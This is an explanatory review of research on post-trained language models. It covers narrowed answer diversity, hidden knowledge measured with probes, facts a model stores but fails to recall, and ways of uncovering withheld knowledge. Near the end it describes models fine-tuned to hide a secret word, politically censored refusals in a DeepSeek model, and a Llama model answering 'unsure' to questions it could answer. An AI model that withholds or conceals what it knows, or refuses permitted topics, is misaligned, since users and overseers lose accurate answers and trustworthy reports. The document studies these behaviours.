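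The low figure for HumanEval may be a result of how similarity was measured. Sentence embeddings don't capture program structure well, and when programs were compared by structure, Think's correct programs looked much more alike than the base model's. But the published figures for that comparison, 0.53 for Think and 0.89 for the base model, come from different sets of problems.

The narrowing reduces how much a model gains from voting, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had at most 7 points to gain, but the researchers found the same pattern between models of equal accuracy. On one set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model that was prevented from reasoning both scored about 49% on single answers. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were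 twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so the loss of diversity is harder to attribute to the removal of errors. On PRISM, which covers disputed values, Think lost 78% of its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures show a narrower range of answers but don't identify which viewpoints disappeared.

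### How reinforcement learning magnifies small preferences

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers. Developers commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average reward − β × KL(model‖base).

The penalty is a reverse divergence, and β sets its strength. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* explains that maximising reward without it leads to "distribution collapse". With the penalty, the best possible model has a simple form. If R(y) is the reward for answer y, the model's probability for y is proportional to

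base(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare pairs of answers. Training multiplies the odds of answer 1 against answer 2 by exp((R₁ − R₂)/β). With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by about 10⁴³.

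Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers and to a thief in 30%, and writes nonsense in the other 10%. Let β be 0.1 and the reward for nonsense be 0. If each metaphor has a reward of 1, the nonsense practically disappears and the river and the thief rise to 67% and 33%, which keeps their ratio at two to one. If the thief's reward is 0.8 instead, its share drops to about 6%, and at 0.5 it drops to 0.3%, so a small preference for one good answer can nearly eliminate another.

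When correct answers receive equal rewards, training preserves their relative probabilities from the base model, so an answer that was rare relative to the other correct ones stays rare. Weakening the penalty for diverging from the base model doesn't help, because the penalty's weight, β, cancels out when the rewards are equal. Replacing the penalty with a forward KL divergence doesn't help either.

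Real training can narrow answers further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In theory the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same, but in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model was more likely to produce.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers an explanation for the lost variety. When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the ideal result as β shrinks is the base model with the wrong answers filtered out, which keeps all the variety among correct answers. But a real network usually can't represent that filtered model exactly, so training can only produce an approximation. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model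 is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost as the base model does. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. In this example, the second candidate scores higher on the training objective once β falls below about 0.06.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward fewer distinct answers to the reward term, and says the penalty only opposes that pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common answers receive less reward.

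### Do human raters prefer the typical?

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling in 2025, instead attribute the narrower range of answers to the ratings, arguing that human annotators favour familiar text. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the evidence, annotators tended to prefer answers to which base models assigned higher probability, even among answers matched for correctness.

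The formula shows what such a taste would do. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus α × ln base(y), where α measures how strongly raters prefer typical answers. The best model's probability for y is then proportional to

base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

If α equals β, training squares the base model's odds, so two to one becomes four to one. If α is four times β, two to one becomes 32 to one. The two explanations are compatible because the annotators' taste creates a reward gap and the training objective magnifies it. But they differ on unbiased raters. The typicality account predicts that equally good answers would then keep their base ratio, while the experiment with 1 and 2 suggests that training could still narrow the range.

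Neither explanation accounts for the largest losses in Olmo 3, which came from training on examples, before any preferences or rewards were used. Both may apply to the 23% that Instruct lost in preference training, because the usual method, DPO, is designed to reach the same best model as the formula. In an image model, however, DPO seemed to bring the mix of concepts closer to that of real pictures. Human taste can't be the whole cause of Instruct's loss, because some of its preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgements, though that model may have picked up the same bias from human ratings.

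### Deleted or buried?

The formula never sets an answer's probability to zero if the base model could produce it. But if the base model gave an answer 1% of the time, the answer's reward is 1 below its competitors', and β is 0.1, it would appear about once in two million samples after post-training. In practice the answer would be missing, even though the model could still produce it.

Large samples contain many rare words. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) used 16 models to generate 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one family opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model rhymed about 3,800 to 6,900 different words. The most common 1% of words accounted for 46% to 62% of all word uses (counting a word once per poem), compared with 25% in a collection of published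 human poems.

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models have large poetic vocabularies but rarely use most of the words in them. The human comparison is rough, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems and the human collection has only 1,442. A larger collection contains more distinct words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text. The rare words may also come from the variety of topics in the prompts rather than from varied answers to any one prompt. Without the base models' poems, the results can't show how much of the repetition post-training caused.

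Rewording the prompt is a more direct test, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to their plain request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied by the embedding measures. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea clearly fell, from 48% to about 34% with the most effective prompts. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4 with those prompts, which could be chance.

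Karouzos and colleagues concluded from a different test that changing how a trained model is run at inference time is not enough to restore diversity. When they stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, accuracy fell by as much as 32% and variety did not return, so the written reasoning was not what restricted the answers. But this was the only inference-time change they tested, and it was not designed to increase variety. Springer and colleagues tested prompts designed for that purpose, including requests for several different stories at once. These prompts made the stories more varied, but still less varied than those from the base models.

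Some training also weakens a model's ability to give a particular answer on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call this ability steerability. They trained three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group. Each training run consistently favoured one side. With neutral prompts, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. After more training, they often chose it even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other view.

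In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama 3.1 models that had almost entirely lost both abilities and briefly fine-tuned them to match answers to views. Success rates for both abilities rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained preference on neutral prompts.

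The quick recovery suggests that the training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it. However, the matching questions were worded much like the requests for a particular view, so the models may have relearned part of the skill. The loss also depended on the format. Some models that no longer picked the other side's answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too.

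### Confined internal trajectories

In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) propose that mode collapse occurs because the model's internal state gets trapped in a small region with few dimensions. The state changes with every token, tracing a path as the model writes. To measure the path's dimension, they count the pairs of points on it that lie within a distance ε of each other. If the count grows in proportion to ε^d, the path has dimension d.

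In their experiments, d dropped sharply when a model began repeating the same sentence. They then weakened the most persistent patterns in the model's value cache, which stores the information about earlier tokens that attention passes on. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of texts that escaped collapse from 8% to 56%.

This supports the idea for loops within one long text, but it is weak evidence about the answers lost in post-training. A model can write 16 stories that contain no loops but are all set in a lighthouse. One of their clearest examples of looping also comes from a base model, which had no post-training. They calculated d from the next-token probabilities, which are the network's output, so d only indirectly describes the internal state. A closer test would compare how widely the internal states spread across many answers to the same prompt, in a base model and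 in the assistant trained from it.

### Keeping the range of answers

Users can recover some variety without retraining. Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the user then drawing one answer according to those probabilities. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o was allowed to list up to 100 answers, it covered 78% of them with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 76% with a similar prompt that didn't ask for probabilities. A plain request for all the answers, placed in the user's message, covered 93%.

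Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied characters' names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. Normally, two randomly chosen characters from the same model had the same name 7.3% of the time. Banning the most common names mostly made other names common instead. Having the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities, worked much better and cut repetition by 89%. Adding a running count of names already used raised the reduction to 95%.

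Developers can change the training instead. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely. If z is the good answer that the base model finds most likely, every other good answer y receives the reward

R(z) + β [ln base(z) − ln base(y)],

so rarer answers get a larger bonus, which exactly cancels the base model's imbalance. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. On creative questions the results were mixed. The better version gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.0 for the base model. But the distance in meaning between answers stayed at 0.19, below the base model's 0.22.

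Dierking and colleagues' method lets the developer specify how often each viewpoint should appear and penalises the model for departing from that mix. In two preliminary tests, the model's mix of views on one question of values moved closer to the target while the model learned to favour one side of a different question.

Springer and colleagues separate the choice of subject from the writing. In the original training data, each document begins with a short description of features such as its topic and setting. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write an answer that fits a given description, but not which descriptions to choose, so that choice should stay as varied as it was in the base model. On the story prompts, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap between an ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. The method requires adding descriptions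 to the original training data, so developers can't simply apply it to an existing assistant.

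## Testing whether a language model knows an answer it never gives

When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, the open model Gemma 2 9B usually answers "BMW". Volvo Buses makes the B58, a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. In 1,000 samples, the model sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Inside-Out* to ask whether a model can hold more facts than its answers show, which they call hidden knowledge. They test this by giving the model the missing answer and comparing that answer's score with the scores of wrong answers.

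### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of these pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs where the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, and a K of 1 means that every right answer beats every wrong one. K depends on where the scores come from, and the researchers compared four sources. The first three are external, because they use only the model's output probabilities:

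- **Writing probability:** the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities.
- **Length-adjusted probability:** the same product, averaged per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- **P(True):** the probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt shows it the answer and asks.
- **Probe:** a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state after the question and answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct.

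A model has hidden knowledge, by this definition, if the probe's average K is clearly higher than that of every external score. The bus question shows how the calculation works with one right answer and four wrong ones:

| Answer | Writing probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
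| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **0/4** | **0/4** | **3/4** | **4/4** |

"Volvo Buses" has the lowest writing probability of the five answers. P(True) scores it above three of the wrong answers but level with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as a win. Only the probe ranks it first. The published calculation also counts "Volvo" as correct, which gives eight pairs and K values of 3/8, 2/8, 5/8 and 8/8.

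K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe assigned the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a 46.5% chance of being correct, so a yes-or-no test with a 50% cutoff would have narrowly classified it as wrong.

### How much the probe found

The study covered three open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each answered about 1,700 questions about whom people married, which companies made certain products, which labels signed musicians and who wrote particular books. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and had another language model mark them. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it to the list of answers.

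The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four subjects. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (0.7 is 40% higher than 0.5, for example). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

P(True) was always the best external score. In Llama it came fairly close to the probe, so asking that model to check an answer revealed much of what its internal state revealed. The gap between writing an answer and recognising it can therefore be partly detected without probing the model. The definition requires the probe to beat *every* external score, but the study tried only three, and a better prompt might reveal more.

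For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. That share falls to 7.2% when the model's probability of writing the reference answer must also be below 1%. By the 3/n rule, the model's chance of writing an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples is below about 0.3%.

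The probe was far from reliable, though. The models' most direct answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer when it was missing from the samples raised it to 32.0%. A perfect judge would have scored 44.3% on the samples alone, so the probe often failed to pick a right answer that the model had written. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing in those cases.

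### Could the probe be doing the judging?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it might succeed because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model knows. It can't have memorised who makes the B58, because the researchers trained it on 2,000 questions about other facts and removed overlaps with the test questions. But it could have learned what right answers tend to look like.

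Gekhman and colleagues guarded against two shortcuts a probe could take. It could track how likely the model is to write an answer, but then it would rank answers no better than that probability does. It could also learn to recognise familiar questions, because a model's right answers come mostly from familiar questions and its wrong ones from unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore trained the probe on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The test also compares only answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't favour any of them.

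Even with these controls, the probe may have learned to give higher scores to tidy, database-style names. The right answers in its training data all matched the wording of the reference database, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The missing right answers that the researchers added to the test also used the database's wording, so they could have scored well because of their style.

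Those added answers were also the only candidates the model had not written. If the probe tends to favour names the model would rarely write, the right answer could score highest for that reason alone. Adding some wrong answers that the model never wrote, such as Scania or Volvo Trucks in the bus example, would test this. The probe's training should have pushed it the other way, since the right answers in training were the model's own first choices, but the test is still needed.

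*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives a reason to take the doubt about wording seriously. When models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on internal states. Running such a classifier on the candidate answers in the hidden-knowledge study would show how much of the 40% depends on the model's internals.

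### What critics of probing have found

Villuri and colleagues also cite two older warnings about probes. Belinkov pointed out that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. Hewitt and Liang argued that a probe's accuracy means little without a control showing how much the probe could learn by itself.

In their main experiment, Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half were invalid, each differing from a valid conclusion by a single edit. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe on its internal states scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5).

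Most of this information had reached the output. Without any probe, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The difference was larger for valid conclusions, but "yes" always scored higher, so the model never answered "no". Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, a larger model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

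A misplaced cutoff can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. But the experiment shows why researchers should compare a probe's success with the model's output scores and not just with its final answer, since a model that always says "yes" can seem to have hidden knowledge when it is only badly calibrated.

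A probe's success may not depend on anything specific to the model it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's internal state, taken after it had read only the question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. For most models and subjects, probes that read a different model's state did about as well. About 80% of the time, the models agreed on which factual questions they got right, so a sign that a question was hard for one model also helped predict whether another would get it wrong.

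On the questions where two models disagreed, a model's own internal state gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The state therefore seems to hold some information about the model's own memory of facts, but ordinary tests don't separate this information from signs of general difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues also describe a finding by Chi and colleagues that a model's internal state looks the same when it recalls a false association as when it recalls a true one. A probe may therefore detect that the model has retrieved something without detecting whether it is correct.

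*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained more than 2,000 probes to separate true statements from false ones across four model families. The probes did this less well as the wording of the statements became less similar to the training text. A probe may therefore fail to find a fact because of how the statement is worded.

### Recognising an answer and knowing it

People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and few would say they knew it as well as someone who could recall it. K measures only recognition, which Gekhman and colleagues count as knowledge by definition. They acknowledge that they didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that links France with Paris also knows that Paris is in France. Their definition covers every wording of a question, but they tested only one to keep the experiment manageable.

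*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an even looser test, which looks for the right answer among the model's highest-scoring tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B succeeded 17.2% of the time with its top token and 57.9% with its top five. But a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, as "Johnson" does with "John Smith", so the second figure probably includes many accidental matches.

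A test by Tao and colleagues is more convincing because the model had to produce the answer. Their prompt allowed models to reply "unsure". With that reply blocked, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the most popular DBpedia subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. The model had therefore replied "unsure" to many questions it could answer correctly, which is not the same as deliberately withholding the answers.

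### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use only a model's answers, without probes, to distinguish a fact the model has not stored (an empty shelf) from one it has stored but can't reach (a lost key). This let them test closed models as well as open ones, 13 in all, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They count a fact as *encoded*, meaning stored, if the model can reproduce it in its original setting:

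1. Take the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact and cut it off just before the answer. A passage about the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, ends with "along with bassist", and the missing name is Bobby Paterson.
2. Have the model continue the passage. Separately, replace the unfinished sentence with a direct question.
3. Draw eight responses to each task with the model's thinking (its written reasoning before an answer) turned off, and have another model grade them.
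4. Count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right.

The test for *recall* removes the passage and is much stricter. It consists of four questions: two wordings of the direct question, about the bassist, and two of the reverse question, about which band Paterson helped form. The model must answer each of the four correctly more than half the time. The results, as percentages of all facts, include these:

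| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but did not directly recall 26% to 34%. Even with thinking, they failed to recall 11% to 12%. The main problem was missing knowledge for the smallest model and trouble recalling encoded facts for the largest.

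The two definitions make this gap as wide as possible, because a fact counts as encoded with one success but as recalled only with four. When the larger models answered without thinking, 40% to 50% of the facts that failed the recall test failed only on the reverse questions. A model might name the bassist every time it is given the band but fail to name the band when given the bassist, so "not recalled" doesn't mean that the model never gives the answer.

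The encoding test may also be too easy, because details in the passages, which are about 100 words long, could help a model guess. The researchers used another model to select answers that should be hard to guess, and encoding stayed nearly complete in the best models even when almost every response had to be right. Repeating the test with facts that became public after a model's training would show how often the passage alone is enough.

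Two patterns support the idea that many of these facts are stored but hard to recall. First, the gap between popular and unpopular pages was larger for recall than for storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular, but it directly recalled only 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts. Second, reverse questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but not when the model could choose from four options. The models could often recognise the band's name even when they couldn't produce it.

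In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models had not recalled directly, but at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Answering these questions takes no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. However, a fact that is easy to guess from a passage may also be easier to work out by reasoning, which would explain some of the difference.

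Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge that probes detect may be the same phenomenon. If so, the model would give the answer in the right context.

### Supplying the first token

The smallest useful context may be the start of the answer. People with a word on the tip of their tongue often find it when someone gives them the first sound. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar cue on 16 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, starting each model's reply with the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue.

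The test excluded questions with single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer. Across three sets of English questions, the cue corrected 22% to 49% of each model's errors, and more than 40% in all but the three weakest models. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, made 3,058 errors. The cue corrected 46.7% of them but made 4.2% of the model's correct answers wrong.

Starting the reply for the model did not by itself improve accuracy. A random first token lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points, and a neutral opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference.

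But the right token also reveals part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris from the letter P. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about places, and swapped their cues, so each token was the right start for one question and a wrong start for the other. They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's likely candidates, and compared cases where the model had given the two starts similar probabilities.

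They then measured the model's uncertainty as it continued from each start. If the cue only narrowed the options, the right start should lead to the more confident continuation in about half of the questions. The actual shares were higher in all four models tested:

| Model | Right start continued more confidently |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.2% |
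| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% |

These differences are modest but far too large to be chance. If a model recognised the right start in some questions and its confidence favoured the right start half the time by chance in the others, figures of 60% to 67% would mean that it recognised the start in only 20% to 33% of all the questions. Some of that could come from looser associations, such as a French-sounding name in a question about France. The control therefore shows that models recognise some answers they fail to start, but it doesn't show this for every answer the cue corrected.

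Many of the errors that the cue corrected can also be corrected by reasoning. With written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B answered 77% of these questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Sok and colleagues treat success in these attempts as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues tested encoding with thinking turned off and required more than half of the responses to be right. One correct answer in 16 is much weaker evidence, since it could be a lucky guess.

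Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters for each answer and keep the continuation it scored highest. At least one continuation was right for two-thirds of the questions, but the method raised accuracy only about as much as an ordinary search for high-probability answers. The model was usually more confident in the right start than in most of the alternatives, but it was even more confident in its own wrong start.

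## Studying what a language model has been trained not to say

Developers train language models to decline some questions, and they add filters that block some answers. A user who gets no answer often can't tell whether the model lacks the fact, was trained to withhold it, or produced it only for a filter to block it.

Comparing the same model with and without the filter, or before and after the training, can show whether the filter or the training causes an omission. A model trained to withhold an answer may still give it in an unusual format, or after more training on unrelated text. If the model never learned the fact, none of these changes will make it produce the fact more often than guessing would.

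### A filter on a name

In early December 2024, ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that requests for the name produced an error message and ended the chat. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer and erased the text it had shown. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the fault.

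404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, triggered the same error. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names, including both professors', still triggered it after OpenAI fixed "David Mayer".

Even without OpenAI's statement, the details point to a filter. The answer had begun when it disappeared, so the model was evidently producing text. The same fixed message also appeared for different people, whereas a trained refusal usually varies in wording and covers a subject rather than a particular name.

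The error doesn't show what the model had learned about David Mayer, because a filter on the name would have blocked a correct biography, an invented one, and a reply that the model had no information about him.

### How a model declines when it doesn't know

Developers also train assistants to admit ignorance instead of guessing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signal behind such replies. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

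They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the model's internal state at the last token of each name. For each item in the learned dictionary, they calculated

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

An item that was active for 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. The researchers chose the item with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, so an item that worked only for athletes would not be chosen. They chose an item for unknown names in the same way. The "known" item responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" item responded to the invented Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

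The researchers tested whether these directions affect the model's replies by adding them to its internal state. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names and, in one example, a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals. The added vector was about twice as long as the internal state, so these results don't show how much the direction normally affects replies. A better test of the "unknown" direction's normal role was to change the weights so that no layer could add to the internal state along that direction. Refusals then fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

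The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions they found controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour.

Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) describes a similar pathway in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more interpretable approximation of the model, traced how its features influence one another, and tested the resulting account on the real model. They found a group of "can't answer" features that receive input from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model declines by default. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress the "can't answer" group and the model answers.

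The researchers turned these features up or down while the model answered simple questions:

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name | Declines | "Known answer" features up | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Sport of Michael Jordan | Basketball | "Known answer" features down | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
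| Sport of Michael Jordan | Basketball | "Unknown name" features up | Still doesn't decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by other people | "Known answer" features down | Eventually declines |

The third result does not fit the simple account. The other changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

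The Karpathy example suggests that the pathway responds to a familiar name, whether or not the model has the particular fact. Recognising a well-known researcher's name weakened the model's default refusal, and the model then guessed at a paper. The opposite error would cause an omission, because a name that seemed unfamiliar could block a fact the model had stored. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" direction reduces attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts about it, so a false "unknown" signal could hinder recall as well as trigger a refusal. This might explain why Llama 3 70B replied "unsure" to many questions it could answer, though that is a guess.

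Claude's refusals of harmful requests can have different causes inside the network, even when they begin with the same words, "I apologize." Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia but not with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers feed into general "harmful request" features, which then promote a refusal. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features, which suggests that the model learns about dangers first and that fine-tuning later links them to refusing.

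### Listing the topics a model refuses

Developers rarely publish what they have trained a model to refuse, so outsiders first have to find out which topics it avoids. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) define refusal discovery as the task of identifying every topic that a model declines to discuss. Their program gets the model to name topics it treats as sensitive, then uses each one to find others. It merges near-duplicates, sends the model several requests about each remaining topic, and keeps the topic only if the model declines at least half of them. Without this check, the list could include topics that the model calls forbidden but discusses freely.

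The researchers tested the program on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose published safety data cover 36 topics. According to the paper's summary, the program found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the reported rate of 83%. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic related to harmful language, malicious use and privacy. Most of the topics they missed were mild, such as requests for the assistant to share a dream.

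Direct questions worked much less well on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. The program found that the model declined to discuss many subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and protests, which direct questions had not revealed. Llama 3.3 70B discussed these subjects. Comparing the two models is close to comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, so the difference indicates that DeepSeek's fine-tuning introduced the refusals.

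DeepSeek's model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often left the reasoning empty when it refused. In a sample of 300 replies, half of them refusals, the reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals. However, only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals, and forcing the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless questions produced three refusals. Empty reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign of a refusal, but it rarely causes one by itself.

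The search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek's model further to remove its censorship. The resulting model still refused ten groups of political topics when it was compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, but it answered on all ten at full precision. Perplexity's training had apparently suppressed the refusals so weakly that rounding errors could bring them back. An engineer at the company confirmed that its public service had been running the compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

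The program finds refusals but not false or evasive answers. It also can't show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from other training examples.

### Models with a secret word

To measure how well a method recovers withheld knowledge, researchers need to know what the model is withholding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy was trained to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it or confirming a correct guess. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the example hints.

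The researchers tried to read the word from layer 32 while the model was giving hints. One method used the logit lens to find the tokens with the highest average probability, leaving out any that the model had written. Another used a sparse autoencoder to find the most active dictionary items. They compared both with methods that use only the model's text:

| Method | Words found at least once in ten tries | Single tries that were right |
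|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Asking with prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after three rounds of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

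The internal readings clearly did better than asking for the word, but even with five guesses per try, they found fewer words than another model that read the hints and guessed once. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because a model hiding a harmful goal would not give clues. That is reasonable, but it also means the game can't show that anyone needs to look inside the model.

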